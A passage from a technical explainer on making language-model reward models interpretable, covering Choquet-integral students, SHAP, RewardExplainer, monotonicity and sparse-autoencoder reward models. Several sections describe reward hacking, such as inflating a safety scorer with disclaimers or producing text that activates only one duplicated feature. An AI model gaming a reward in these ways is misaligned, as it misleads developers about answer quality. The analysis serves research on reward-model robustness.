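| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | ResNet-18 | 93% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | Vision transformer | 78% | 27% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | Vision transformer | 80% | 21% |

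The student in the first row is more accurate than its teacher, so it must disagree with the teacher on at least some images. Agreement matters more than accuracy for an explanation, so this row may not be the best result even though it looks like it. Atienza and colleagues also define a measure of agreement, but these figures are for accuracy.

The choice of concepts mattered even more. A language model had produced the dictionary used for the table by listing concepts for each class. When Atienza and colleagues replaced it with a dictionary built largely from common English nouns and adjectives, the first student's accuracy fell from 91% to 37%, and "cute" became a leading explanation for cats. Carelessly chosen attributes would probably cause similar problems in a reward model.

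Their charts show, for each class, the three or four most important concepts and a "residual" for all the others. The residual, which is under 20% for deer and about 60% for cats, measures how much of the student the short list omits. It doesn't measure how closely the student matches the teacher, so it can be small even when the student is a bad imitation. A report on a reward model needs to include both the residual and how much of the teacher the student fails to reproduce.

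Even so, a short list can be informative. The classifier identifies deer mainly by the concept "grazing", so the researchers doubted whether it would recognise a deer on a beach. If a reward model scored safety mainly by whether a response had a disclaimer, there would be similar reason to doubt whether it would recognise a safe response without one.

Two design choices limit how the interactions can be interpreted. Atienza and colleagues drew the tree at random, so two concepts can interact directly only if they are in the same group. They found the importances stable between training runs, but they kept the tree fixed across those runs. They also rescaled each image's concept scores to sum to 1, so one score can rise only if others fall. Attribute scores for rewards should not be constrained this way, since an answer can become safer without becoming less correct.

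### Choquet layers as the classifier

CHOQOLATE, from September 2026, uses the first approach. Kazmierczak and colleagues trained two Choquet layers as the classifier itself. The first layer combines the concept scores into eight totals, called nodes, and the second combines the nodes into a score for each class. Class scores lie between 0 and 1, so the researchers divide them by 0.005 before turning them into probabilities. This division serves the same purpose as the scale factor in a reward model.

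They compared the method with four other ways to build a small set of readable nodes. Sparsity in the table is a Gini index, which is 0 if a node relies on all concepts equally and close to 1 if it relies on a single one.

| Task | Concepts | Classes | Accuracy | Best other accuracy | Sparsity | Best other sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building styles | 15 | 4 | 68.9% | 58.1% | 0.70 | 0.39 |
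| Cats, dogs, cars | 39 | 3 | 95.1% | 96.7% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Types of place | 80 | 6 | 64.2% | 56.9% | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Bird species | 226 | 200 | 34.2% | 35.8% | 0.98 | 0.48 |

The nodes are much sparser, with little or no loss of accuracy. The birds row is uncertain because a separate experiment, described as using the same settings, gives 54.6%. The number of weights per node grows quadratically with the number of concepts, but 226 concepts were still manageable.

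However, the interactions contributed little to these results. Kazmierczak and colleagues switched parts of the method on and off in the experiment on types of place. Adding the minima and maxima to a layer of plain weights left accuracy and sparsity essentially unchanged, as long as the weights were non-negative and summed to 1. Without that constraint, the accuracy of a layer with minima and maxima fell from 64.9% to 56.9%. Interactions seemed to help only when combined with the penalty on them, which raised sparsity from 0.69 to 0.77. The experiment supports using monotone layers but gives no reason to expect interactions to improve a reward model's accuracy.

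The training method also affects how to interpret the weights. Kazmierczak and colleagues derive that the gradient for each weight is proportional to the weight itself, so a weight close to zero effectively stops changing. In practice, one concept gains weight early in a node, related concepts then gain weight too, and the rest lose theirs. If two attributes of an answer overlap, such as correctness and honesty, which of them gains the weight may depend on chance. A developer should repeat the training from different starting points before calling an attribute unimportant.

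#### Removing a concept

People can repair a model whose final layer is readable. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so classifiers learn the background instead of the bird. Kazmierczak and colleagues removed the nine background concepts with the edit described earlier, without retraining. Accuracy for the worst-performing combination of bird and background (worst-group accuracy) rose from 46.5% to 68.3%, but the result after the edit has a standard deviation of 10.1 points. Leaving out the background concepts before training gave 60.3%, and retraining with group labels gave 67.3%. On CelebA, where hair colour correlates with gender, the edit raised worst-group accuracy from 23.9% to 37.8%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, while retraining with group labels reached 47.2%.

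As with the removal of correctness in the earlier example, the result depends on how the layer happens to split its weight between plain scores, minima and maxima. The split can even decide whether a second concept survives. With u₁, u₂ and u₃ for three concept scores, take

0.25 · min(u₁, u₂) + 0.25 · max(u₁, u₂) + 0.5 · u₃

and

0.25 · u₁ + 0.25 · u₂ + 0.5 · u₃.

The two versions are the same function. Removing concept 1 from the first leaves only u₃, because the minimum and the maximum both disappear. Removing it from the second leaves ⅓ · u₂ + ⅔ · u₃.

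A safer edit sets the score of concept 1 to zero for every image and then rescales. The minimum becomes 0 and the maximum becomes u₂, so both versions become ⅓ · u₂ + ⅔ · u₃. This matters more for a reward model than in the bird example, because a developer who removes verbosity from the reward would not want to lose part of the weight on correctness because of an accident in training.

### SHAP and its Choquet approximation

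SHAP explains a single prediction of a trained model by giving each input a share of the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. To measure what a set of inputs contributes, SHAP keeps their values, replaces the other inputs with values from the training data, and averages the model's predictions. Each input's share is its Shapley value, calculated from these averages.

For the invented reward model, suppose B is the only answer available for filling in attribute scores. SHAP then splits the difference in predicted reward between A and B, −0.28, into +0.34 for correctness, −0.72 for safety and +0.10 for clarity. The same eight mixtures of A and B give an interaction index of zero for correctness and safety, although the two are strong complements in the capacity. The index is zero because safety never exceeds correctness in these mixtures, so lowering safety from 0.6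 to 0.3 reduces the reward by the same amount whether correctness is 0.6 or 0.9. Both results are correct, since SHAP describes only the step from B to A, whereas the capacity describes the whole function.

An exact calculation needs the model's average prediction for every set of inputs, or 2ᵐ averages for m inputs. Kernel SHAP is faster because it samples the sets that matter most and estimates the Shapley values by weighted regression. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch, 2022) fits a Choquet integral in that regression instead of a sum, which gives interaction indices along with the Shapley values. If the integral is limited to pairs, it has m(m + 1)/2 parameters, or 55 instead of 1,024 for the ten attributes of the paper's diabetes data. In tests on these data and on wine ratings, the method needed fewer evaluations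 than Kernel SHAP for a good approximation. However, Kernel SHAP is exact once it has used every set, whereas the version limited to pairs may not be.

In Pelegrina and colleagues' method, each input is either present or absent, so the Choquet integral is just the weight of the set of present inputs, and the sorting that defines the integral is never used. The method quickly estimates interactions around one answer. But its weights can be negative and change from one prediction to the next, so a developer could not combine many such estimates into a single monotone reward.

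A more basic problem with applying SHAP to a reward model is that its input is text, so one cannot swap an answer's safety value for another answer's. Oprea and Bâra could use SHAP on length or toxicity because their model takes these as numbers. For an ordinary reward model, SHAP can explain the student's prediction or attribute the reward to individual words. To measure how safety affects the teacher's reward, someone has to rewrite the answer to change how safe it is.

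### Testing explanations by rewriting answers

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates such rewriting. Its explainer, a language model, reads two answers that the reward model scored differently and writes short explanations, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context." A second language model tests each explanation by adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower the reward. The explainer learns first from examples by GPT-4o and then from its own explanations, where those that pass both tests are treated as preferred.

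He and colleagues tested three reward models on 300 new pairs each, with three explanations per pair. The share of explanations that passed both tests was 41% to 48% for the best explainer on each reward model, 35% to 38% for GPT-4o, and 19% to 23% for attributes from the fixed list in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*.

Broad attributes from a fixed list therefore did poorly, which is a concern for any Choquet student. But most of the best explanations also failed at least one test, because a description can fit the higher-scoring answer without being the reason for its reward. On one reward model, a judge who saw only the explanation could pick the higher-scoring answer 92% of the time, but only 48% of the explanations passed both edit tests.

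Bad rewriting is probably not the main cause. In a check on 50 pairs, two language-model judges gave the edits average scores above 9 out of 10 for changing the intended behaviour and little else. Some edits still change more than one thing. In one example, a user asks whether a MacBook has three or four legs. Adding a description of the laptop's physical structure to the worse answer raised its reward by 5.73, while removing it from the better answer lowered its reward by only 0.69. In a weighted sum, two edits of equal size would have equal effects, so the gap could reflect an interaction. But the added description probably also corrected an error, because the worse answer claimed that a MacBook has four legs. A developer who uses edits to measure interactions should score the edited answer again on every attribute, not just the one that was meant to change.

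He and colleagues object to attribute-by-attribute methods partly because each new pair needs a new set of rewrites. Their trained explainer needs rewrites only if someone wants to check its output. The table compares what each approach requires for eight attributes.

| Method | What it explains | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choquet student | Rewards across many answers | Attribute scores for many ordinary answers, plus up to 256 artificial versions per prompt, or 37 if only pairs interact |
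| Exact SHAP | One prediction | 256 averages per answer |
| Method of Pelegrina and colleagues, pairs only | One prediction, with pair interactions | 36 parameters per answer, estimated from a sample of the 256 averages |
| RewardExplainer | The difference between two answers, in words | Training the explainer once, then one output per pair and two rewrites for each explanation to be checked |

RewardExplainer gives no formula, so it cannot predict the reward of a new answer or show how two qualities combine. However, it can find qualities that nobody listed in advance. He and colleagues found six suspicious preferences in one reward model, including preferences for padding and for precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They trained the model further on pairs in which the worse answer had one of the preferred qualities, and its score on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from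 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of general preference data raised the score to 76.2, so targeting these preferences accounted for 2.5 of the 8.5 points gained.

A developer could combine the two methods by running the explainer on the answers that the Choquet student predicts worst, adding the qualities it identifies to the list of attributes, and fitting the student again. If the unexplained share is then smaller on new prompts, the added attributes were useful.

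## What monotonicity guarantees and where it is wrong

If one attribute score rises and the others stay fixed, a Choquet integral never falls. Therefore, correcting an answer's facts without making it less safe or less clear cannot lower its reward. This guarantee follows from the capacity alone, so it also holds for answers unlike any in the preference data, which training with a reward tends to produce.

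### Interactions without the constraint

A common way to model interactions in statistics is to multiply attributes. With c for correctness and s for safety, take

total = 0.5 · c + 0.5 · s − 0.6 · c · s.

The reward changes with correctness at a rate of 0.5 − 0.6 · s, where s is safety, so greater correctness lowers the reward once safety exceeds 0.83. A perfectly safe answer gets 0.5 if it is entirely wrong and 0.4 if it is entirely correct. A system that already gives safe answers could therefore raise its reward by getting facts wrong.

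Fallah Tehrani and colleagues point out that simple conditions for keeping such a model monotone are hard to find because each attribute's effect depends on all the others. Non-negative coefficients are enough, but they rule out substitutes. When scores run from 0 to 1, the rate at which utility rises with correctness is lowest at some combination of 0s and 1s for the other scores. A developer only has to check these all-or-nothing cases, which gives the same conditions as for a capacity. Those conditions allow a coefficient of −0.5 here but not −0.6.

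Replacing the product with a minimum does not make the utility monotonic. In 0.5 · c + 0.5 · s − 0.6 · min(c, s), correctness has a weight of −0.1 whenever it is below safety, so raising it lowers the utility even if both are low. *Modelling data by the Choquet integral* calls such weights on sets of attributes a non-monotonic fuzzy measure.

### Noise and small datasets

A fit can produce a negative rate even if nobody's preferences contain one. Suppose correctness really adds 0.1 to the total of a perfectly safe answer, and the fit estimates this number with a normally distributed error. The monotonicity constraint replaces every negative estimate with zero, which is closer to the true value of 0.1.

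| Standard error of the estimate | Chance of a negative estimate | Reduction in expected squared error from the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 31% | 41% |
| 0.10 | 16% | 24% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 4% |

Halving the standard error takes about four times as many comparisons, so the monotonicity constraint helps most when there are few comparisons. These figures are for a single rate. Three attributes give twelve monotonicity conditions, so there are more chances for the estimates to violate one because of noise.

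The experiments by Fallah Tehrani and colleagues only partly fit this argument. Their comparison includes two flexible versions of logistic regression that may violate monotonicity, one with a polynomial kernel and the other with a Gaussian kernel. The table gives choquistic regression's average lead over each, in percentage points of error.

| Share of data used for training | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
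| Lead over the polynomial version | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Lead over the Gaussian version | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The monotone method did better on average at every data size, but its lead did not shrink steadily as the data grew. The methods also differ in ways other than the constraint. In the CHOQOLATE experiment on types of place, accuracy fell when the constraint was removed. This is closer to a direct test, but the experiment also dropped the requirement that the weights sum to 1. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that the constraints act as a "regularizing prior", and report that the constraints hindered the model only on the simplest of four datasets.

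### Monotone preference learning

Research on preference learning also uses "monotone" for a different property. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) calls a learning method monotone if winning an additional comparison never lowers an answer's score. This property concerns how scores respond to new data, whereas the Choquet integral guarantees that raising an attribute's score never lowers the total.

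A method can be monotone in the attributes without being monotone in the comparisons, and vice versa. In their counterexample, answer a has a value of 1 on some feature, answer b has 2, and a person prefers a. Fitting this comparison lowers the weight on the feature, so a's own score falls. A third answer, whose score comes from another feature, is unaffected and can overtake a. Similarly, if someone prefers the less correct of two answers, fitting a Choquet integral may reduce the weight on correctness, which lowers the reward of both answers. Fageot and colleagues prove that the classic Bradley-Terry model, which learns a separate score for each answer, is monotone in the comparisons. But since it ignores attributes, it can rank a less correct answer above one that is otherwise identical.

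Large models can also lack the property. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) trained six Llama models with Direct Preference Optimization, which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. A training step on a comparison sometimes lowered the preferred response's score. They prove a weaker guarantee for a broad class of methods: adding a comparison with a very small weight to a well-determined fit never reduces the preferred response's lead over the rejected one. In the example above, a's score falls, but b's falls twice as far.

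Fageot and colleagues also give conditions on the features that guarantee the stronger property. These conditions hold, for example, when each item belongs to one category and also has its own score, like videos grouped by channel. Attribute scores generally do not meet them, as the counterexample with a single feature shows. In simulations with random features, the property was much less likely to hold when items far outnumbered features, as they do in preference datasets scored on a few attributes.

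### Faulty scorers

Monotonicity also does not prevent exploitation. The total is monotone in the attribute scores, not in the qualities they are meant to measure, so inflating a score never lowers the total. Suppose the safety scorer overrates answers that contain disclaimers. Adding a disclaimer to answer A raises its safety score from 0.3 to 0.6 without making it safer. A's total then rises from 0.52 to 0.70, above B's 0.59.

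Complementarity can make the problem worse because the reward depends more on the weakest attribute, so a system gains more by inflating that attribute's score. Safety is A's lowest score, so it has a weight of 0.6 in the Choquet integral, compared with 0.45 in the weighted sum.

Small errors in the attribute scores cause only small errors in the total. Sebag (2022), in *NN-based Hierarchical Choquet Integrals*, lists the integral as 1-Lipschitz, which implies that if no attribute score is wrong by more than 0.1, neither is the total. A weighted mean also has this property, and the property does not help when a scorer is badly wrong.

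### Length, caution and refusal

Some attributes are good only up to a point. Suppose readers prefer a 300-word answer to a 100-word answer and a 900-word answer that are equally good in other respects. No function that only rises or only falls with word count fits both preferences. A developer who fits such a function anyway may find a weight near zero and wrongly conclude that readers don't care about length.

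Whether more caution improves a response depends on the context as well as on how much caution the response already contains. One warning about dosage improves a medical answer and a fifth makes it tedious, while a bread recipe may need none. Refusal is either present or absent, so its value cannot peak at a middle level, but it still depends on the request. It is right to refuse someone who asks for help poisoning a person, but not someone who asks about a headache.

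The value of an attribute can also change sign with another attribute. The reader in the first example may think that clear writing makes unsafe advice worse. With l for clarity, the terms

−0.1 · l + 0.4 · min(s, l)

express this view. Clarity earns 0.3 per unit up to the level of safety and loses 0.1 per unit above it. But clarity alone would then have a weight of −0.1, which no capacity allows. The closest a capacity can come is to give clarity no credit above the level of safety.

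Monotonicity guarantees only that the total won't fall when one score rises and the others stay fixed. If dangerous instructions become clearer, a good safety scorer should lower the safety score, and the total can then fall without violating monotonicity. This requires a scorer that measures how usable the dangerous content is, not just whether it is present.

### Repairs and their costs

**Reversing a scale.** If less of an attribute is always better, the developer can replace its score x with 1 − x and rename it, for example from "verbosity" to "concision". Fallah Tehrani and colleagues do this for attributes with a negative influence. The model stays about as readable as before, but the integral now compares concision with other attributes, such as safety, so the developer has to check again that their scores are on a common scale. The attribute's direction must also be the same for all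 answers, and the developer has to know it in advance or try both.

**Single-peaked marginal utility functions.** *On the Identifiability of Hierarchical Decision Models* (Bresson, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a house buyer who wants a large road nearby, but not so near that it is noisy. For this buyer, 0.1 km is too close, 2 km is ideal and 10 km is too far. The marginal utility function rises to a peak at 2 km and then falls, and the Choquet integral combines the resulting utilities as usual. For response length, such a function might assign a utility of 0.5 at 100 words, 1 at 300 words and 0.5 at 700 words.

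In the neural-network version that Sebag describes, the location of the peak is an additional parameter, and a selector learns which shape fits an attribute best. The total remains monotone in the utilities, but not in the word count. An answer with a length utility of 0.5 could be too short or too long, so a readable breakdown has to include the word count and the curve.

Bresson and colleagues prove that a model can be uniquely determined even when a utility function has a peak. If two models combine the attributes in the same hierarchy and give the same total for every possible answer, they have the same utility functions and capacities, provided that every attribute matters and every utility function is continuous and ranges from 0 to 1. A preference dataset contains far less information than the totals for every possible answer.

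A single peak also makes the ideal length the same for every prompt, but a haiku should be shorter than a tutorial. A developer can instead reword the attribute, for example as "no longer than the question requires" or "refuses only harmful requests", so that a higher score is better by definition. But this leaves the difficult judgement to the scorer, and the formula no longer shows whether a low score means too many words or too few.

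**Bi-capacities.** Grabisch and Labreuche introduced these in 2002 for scales with a neutral level, on which good scores are positive and bad scores negative. The simplest version uses one capacity for the good scores and another for the sizes of the bad ones:

total = the Choquet integral of the good scores − the Choquet integral of the bad scores.

Suppose an answer scores +0.8 for correctness, −0.4 for safety and +0.4 for clarity. Under the running example's capacity, the positive scores contribute 0.4 · 0.4 + 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.28. If the second capacity gives safety alone a weight of 0.9, the negative score subtracts 0.36, and the total is −0.08. The model can therefore penalise poor safety heavily even if it rewards good safety alone only modestly. The same could be appropriate for caution, since a missing warning may do more harm than an extra one does good.

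A general bi-capacity assigns a weight to every combination of good and bad attributes, with the rest neutral. There are 27 such combinations for three attributes and more than a billion for 19. Two attributes can be complements when both are good and substitutes when both are bad, so a single interaction index per pair is no longer enough to describe them. Each attribute also needs a neutral level, and these levels have to be comparable across attributes.

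A bi-capacity is also monotone, so it cannot represent an ideal length or a penalty for clear but unsafe advice. It changes how much an improvement counts, but an improvement never lowers the total.

### Evidence of absence

The absence of a feature can be evidence for a classification. For example, a picture without visible ears is more likely to show a car than a cat. Kazmierczak and colleagues concede that CHOQOLATE's explanations never show this kind of evidence, because every concept has a non-negative weight. The missing ears still make "car" more probable by keeping the scores for "cat" and "dog" low, but the score for "car" has no term for the absence of ears.

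A reward model has no competing classes, so the absence of insults cannot raise a monotone reward unless "free of insults" is itself an attribute. Adding that attribute is another case of reversing a scale, and it works only for faults that someone thought to list. Such attributes also clutter the breakdown, because nearly every answer gets credit for them. A developer comparing two answers can hide the terms that are equal for both.

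### Testing the constraint

A fair test of the monotonicity constraint compares two models that differ only in that constraint. Pelegrina and colleagues note that the Choquet integral works with a game as well as a capacity. A game also assigns weights to sets of attributes, but it need not be monotone. The developer can therefore keep the same minima and drop only the monotonicity conditions.

1. Fit both versions to the same comparisons, with the same utilities, the same limit on the size of interacting sets and the same penalty on the weights.
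2. Compare their accuracy and their loss on prompts that neither fit used.
3. Repeat the comparison with a quarter, a half and all of the training data.
4. If the unconstrained version predicts better, find out which conditions it violates and which attributes they involve.

If the violations are only noise, the constrained version should be more accurate with little training data, and the two should converge as the data grow. If the constraint is wrong for some attribute, the unconstrained version should be more accurate once there is enough training data. Detecting a small difference requires a large test set. If the two versions disagree on 4% of pairs, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points with 1,000 test pairs and 0.2 with 10,000.

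The constraint can be wrong even when accuracy is equal, because the cases that violate it may be rare in the data. Few datasets contain many pairs of unsafe answers that differ only in clarity. To test for this problem, a developer can write 200 such pairs and ask people which answer is better. If people choose the less clear answer in 120 pairs, the result is almost three standard errors from an even split, which is good evidence that clarity should sometimes lower the reward.

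## From a few attributes to thousands of learned features

A developer could take the inputs of the Choquet integral from inside the reward model instead of listing attributes by hand. Training a neural network produces learned features, which are directions or units that nobody names in advance. Researchers can extract tens of thousands of them from a single layer, but the number of unknowns in a capacity grows quickly with the number of inputs.

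| Inputs | General capacity, free parameters | General capacity, monotonicity conditions | 2-additive capacity, free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 80 | 14 |
| 19 (ArmoRM) | 524,286 | 4,980,736 | 189 |
| 226 (CHOQOLATE's bird concepts) | about 10⁶⁸ | about 10⁷⁰ | 25,650 |
| 65,536 (learned features) | a number with 19,729 digits | a number with 19,733 digits | about 2.1 billion |

A general capacity on n inputs has 2ⁿ − 2 free weights and n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ monotonicity conditions, while a 2-additive capacity has n(n + 1)/2 − 1 free masses.

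Limiting interactions to pairs does not always keep the number of monotonicity conditions manageable. In *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, Grabisch and Labreuche (2016) study models that sum one function for each attribute and one for each pair, without requiring the attributes to share a scale. With ten attributes rated on five levels, such a model has 1,175 unknowns but more than 78 million monotonicity conditions. They prove that any such model that is monotone can be split into terms that are each monotone, which leaves 1,840 conditions to check. This could suit a developer who has a few rated attributes and doubts that their scales match. For ArmoRM's 19 attributes at five levels, the model would have 4,370 unknowns instead of 189.

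### Reward models built on sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a combination of a few learned features. In Llama-3 8B, the state at one token is a list of 4,096 numbers, which are hard to interpret one by one. The autoencoder's encoder turns them into a much longer list that is almost entirely zeros. Each nonzero entry is the activation of one feature. The decoder multiplies each active feature's fixed direction by its activation and adds the results to rebuild the original state. Training makes the rebuilt state as close to the original as possible. In the common TopK version, the encoder keeps only the K largest activations.

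Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM this way. They trained an autoencoder on web text, attached its encoder to the middle layer of a Llama model and discarded the layers above. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this gives 65,536 features, of which 192 are active for any one answer. A linear head then computes the reward:

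reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₆₅₅₃₆z₆₅₅₃₆,

where z is a feature's activation and w its weight. Zhang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the head and the lower layers on 80,000 comparisons.

GPT-4o described each feature after training, based on the texts that activated it. A feature for calculations and programming had a weight of +0.000801, and one for harmful actions and advice had a weight of −0.000877. Multiplying the weight of one safety feature by a constant raised the rewards for safe answers to safety prompts and left most other rewards nearly unchanged.

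SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. ArmoRM scored 66.5, the ordinary reward model Skywork-Llama-8B 71.8, and GPT-4.1 as a judge 72.3. With an untrained encoder of the same size, SARM's score fell to 68.4, so the learned features helped. Adding more features did not help much in tests on a smaller Llama model, where the score stayed between 62.5 and 63.9 as the number of features rose from 8 to 32 times the size of the internal state.

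Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used far fewer features in *SparseRM*. From existing autoencoders, they selected 128 features that were active more often in preferred answers and 128 that were active more often in rejected ones. For each answer, they measured how far the model's internal state points in the direction of each feature. They trained a small neural network with 512 hidden units, rather than a linear head, on about 1,000 comparisons per task. The table shows its accuracy in percent with different inputs, using Gemma-2-9B.

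| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Feature activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Whole internal state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions cost only 1.4 to 2.9 points. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected features mean anything in particular.

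Autoencoders can also help adjust and analyse existing reward models. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses formatting features while the model scores an answer, without retraining it. The *reward-lens* library uses each feature's direction and the reward head's weights to calculate how much the feature adds to the reward. However, an autoencoder never reconstructs the model's internal state perfectly, so even all the features together leave some of the variation in reward unexplained.

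### What a linear head gives up

SARM's linear head has the same compensation problem as any weighted sum. With the weights above, 1.1 units of the calculation feature offset one unit of harmful advice. The network in SparseRM can represent interactions, but they are not explicit, and the network is not constrained to be monotone.

The linear head may lose less than it seems to, because the layers below it can combine qualities before they reach the head. One of SARM's negative features responds to instructions for illegal acts, so it already combines being instructive with being illegal. A Choquet head would capture only the interactions that the features don't already contain.

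Replacing the linear head with a Choquet integral also makes negative features harder to handle, because a capacity has no negative weights. Reversing those features would add thousands of terms to the breakdown that give credit to nearly every answer. A bi-capacity avoids this, but its simplest version doesn't model interactions between good and bad features, and a developer would probably most want to see how useful content interacts with harmful content.

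The Shapley value, used as the importance index, also becomes hard to interpret. It gives equal total weight to every possible number of other active features, from 0 to 65,535. But no answer in SARM has more than 192 active features, so 99.7% of the weight goes to answers that cannot occur.

### Rare features seldom meet

Suppose a developer fits a 2-additive capacity to SARM's features anyway. The 80,000 comparisons contain 160,000 answers, and each answer has 192 active features, which form 18,336 pairs. There are 2.1 billion possible pairs, so the two features in a pair are active together in an average of 1.4 answers. At most 1.4% of the pairs can be active together in 100 or more answers.

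If two features are never active together, the lower of their activations is always zero. Their interaction then adds nothing to any total, so the data cannot determine it. The developer would need almost six million comparisons to raise the average to 100 answers per pair.

Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that quadratic growth in the number of weights "rules out" using CHOQOLATE on the features of sparse autoencoders. A node in their first layer has 51,076 weights for 226 concepts and would have 4.3 billion for 65,536 features. That is a lot, but SARM itself has 4.3 billion parameters, and a program could skip the pairs that are inactive in a given answer. The lack of data is harder to solve.

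### A duplicated attribute

Suppose two features both measure correctness and had equal values in every training answer. Call them c₁ and c₂, and let the true total be

0.4 · c + 0.3 · s + 0.3 · min(c, s),

where s is safety. Many capacities fit equally well, because the credit for correctness can go to either copy or be shared. In the last three rows of the table, the copies share the interaction with safety equally, and the rows differ in where the 0.4 goes.

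| Weight on correctness | Importance of c₁ | Importance of c₂ | Interaction of c₁ and c₂ | Total for c₁ = 0.9, c₂ = 0.3, s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on c₁ | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Half on each | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.56 |
| On the lower of the two | 0.275 | 0.275 | +0.4 | 0.44 |
| On the higher of the two | 0.275 | 0.275 | −0.4 | 0.68 |

The importance of safety is 0.45 in every row, and the importances of the two copies always sum to 0.55. Everything else in the table depends on the penalty or the starting point of the fit. This matters for training because the system could learn to write text that activates only one copy. The last column shows that the reward for such text could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.72, even in this short table.

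Near-copies seem uncommon. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found few features with nearly the same direction in any of their autoencoders. Features with different directions can still overlap in meaning. SARM, for example, has separate negative features for harmful advice, for violence and crime, for instructions to commit illegal acts, and for the risks of getting caught. The fit may divide importance among these features in a partly arbitrary way.

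### Doubtful labels and missing scales

A feature can respond to text that its description doesn't cover. The SARM feature that GPT-4o labelled "ethical considerations" also responds to a polite offer to answer further questions. The features for "general advice" and for calculations respond to the same sentence about reusable code. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), a feature that seemed to represent words such as "remember" and "must" also responded to common function words, and the researchers call their interpretation only suggestive. A positive interaction between "ethical considerations" and calculations might therefore mean only that people like mathematical answers with a friendly closing line.

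Automatic descriptions of an autoencoder's features can score highly even when the underlying model has learned nothing from text. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports this for autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 model with random weights.

Activations also lack the common scale that a Choquet integral needs, because they start at zero but have no natural maximum. Dividing by the largest activation in the dataset makes the scale depend on one extreme answer. Percentiles don't work well either, because the average SARM feature is inactive in 99.7% of answers, which squeezes all its nonzero activations into the top 0.3% of the scale. The directional measurements in SparseRM can be negative, and the lower of two such numbers doesn't indicate whether both qualities are present.

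The limit of 192 active features also often makes it impossible to raise one activation while all others stay fixed, because a feature can become active only by displacing another. The formula is still monotone, but this no longer guarantees that strengthening a good feature won't lower the reward.

### Features that change on retraining

Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders, the type used in SARM, depended more on the starting point than an older type did.

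Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often, and removing them made the reconstructed state only slightly worse. More training reduced their share to about 8%, where it levelled off. None of these experiments used a reward model.

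An interaction between two features can reappear only if both features do. If features reappear independently, two features that each have a 52% chance of reappearing have a 27% chance of both doing so. If each has a 30% chance, the chance for the pair is 9%.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features from different runs span much the same space, even though the individual directions differ. A linear head can adjust to such a change of axes through its weights, but a minimum cannot. Suppose one run measures two qualities as (0.8, 0.2) for one answer and (0.5, 0.5) for another. The minimums are 0.2 and 0.5, so a term that rewards the minimum favours the second answer. If another run measures the sum and the difference of the same qualities, the answers become (1.0, 0.6) and (1.0, 0), and the same term favours the first answer.

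### Selecting features

The simplest remedy is to use fewer features. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, started with 16,384 features of a reward model trained on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They compared each feature's total activation in preferred and rejected answers, had GPT-4o rate how relevant the features with the largest differences were to safety, and kept 32 that received the top rating. They used these features to find training comparisons worth removing, not to compute a reward, but a 2-additive capacity on 32 features would have only 527 free parameters, with nearly 200 comparisons available to fit each one. A 2-additive capacity on the 256 directions in SparseRM would have 32,895, about 33 for every comparison in SparseRM's training data.

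This kind of selection can discard the features that interact most. Suppose a feature responds to step-by-step instructions, which people like in recipes and dislike in answers about weapons. It may be equally active in preferred and rejected answers and so score zero, although its value depends strongly on harm. Shi and colleagues regard it as an advantage that features active in both harmless and harmful contexts count for little, but this makes interactions harder to find. A developer could also keep features whose effect differs between safe and unsafe answers.

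Features can also be selected for stability, which Lim and colleagues predicted from six statistics of a single training run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single predictor was a feature's closeness to its neighbours, with closer features more likely to reappear. Stability also depended on K, with 64% of features stable at K = 64 but only 3% at K = 256.

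Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new autoencoder rebuilt the internal state almost as well as an ordinary one. Using these recurring features makes the inputs more reliable but doesn't give them a common scale or better labels.

### Trees, sparse masses and low rank

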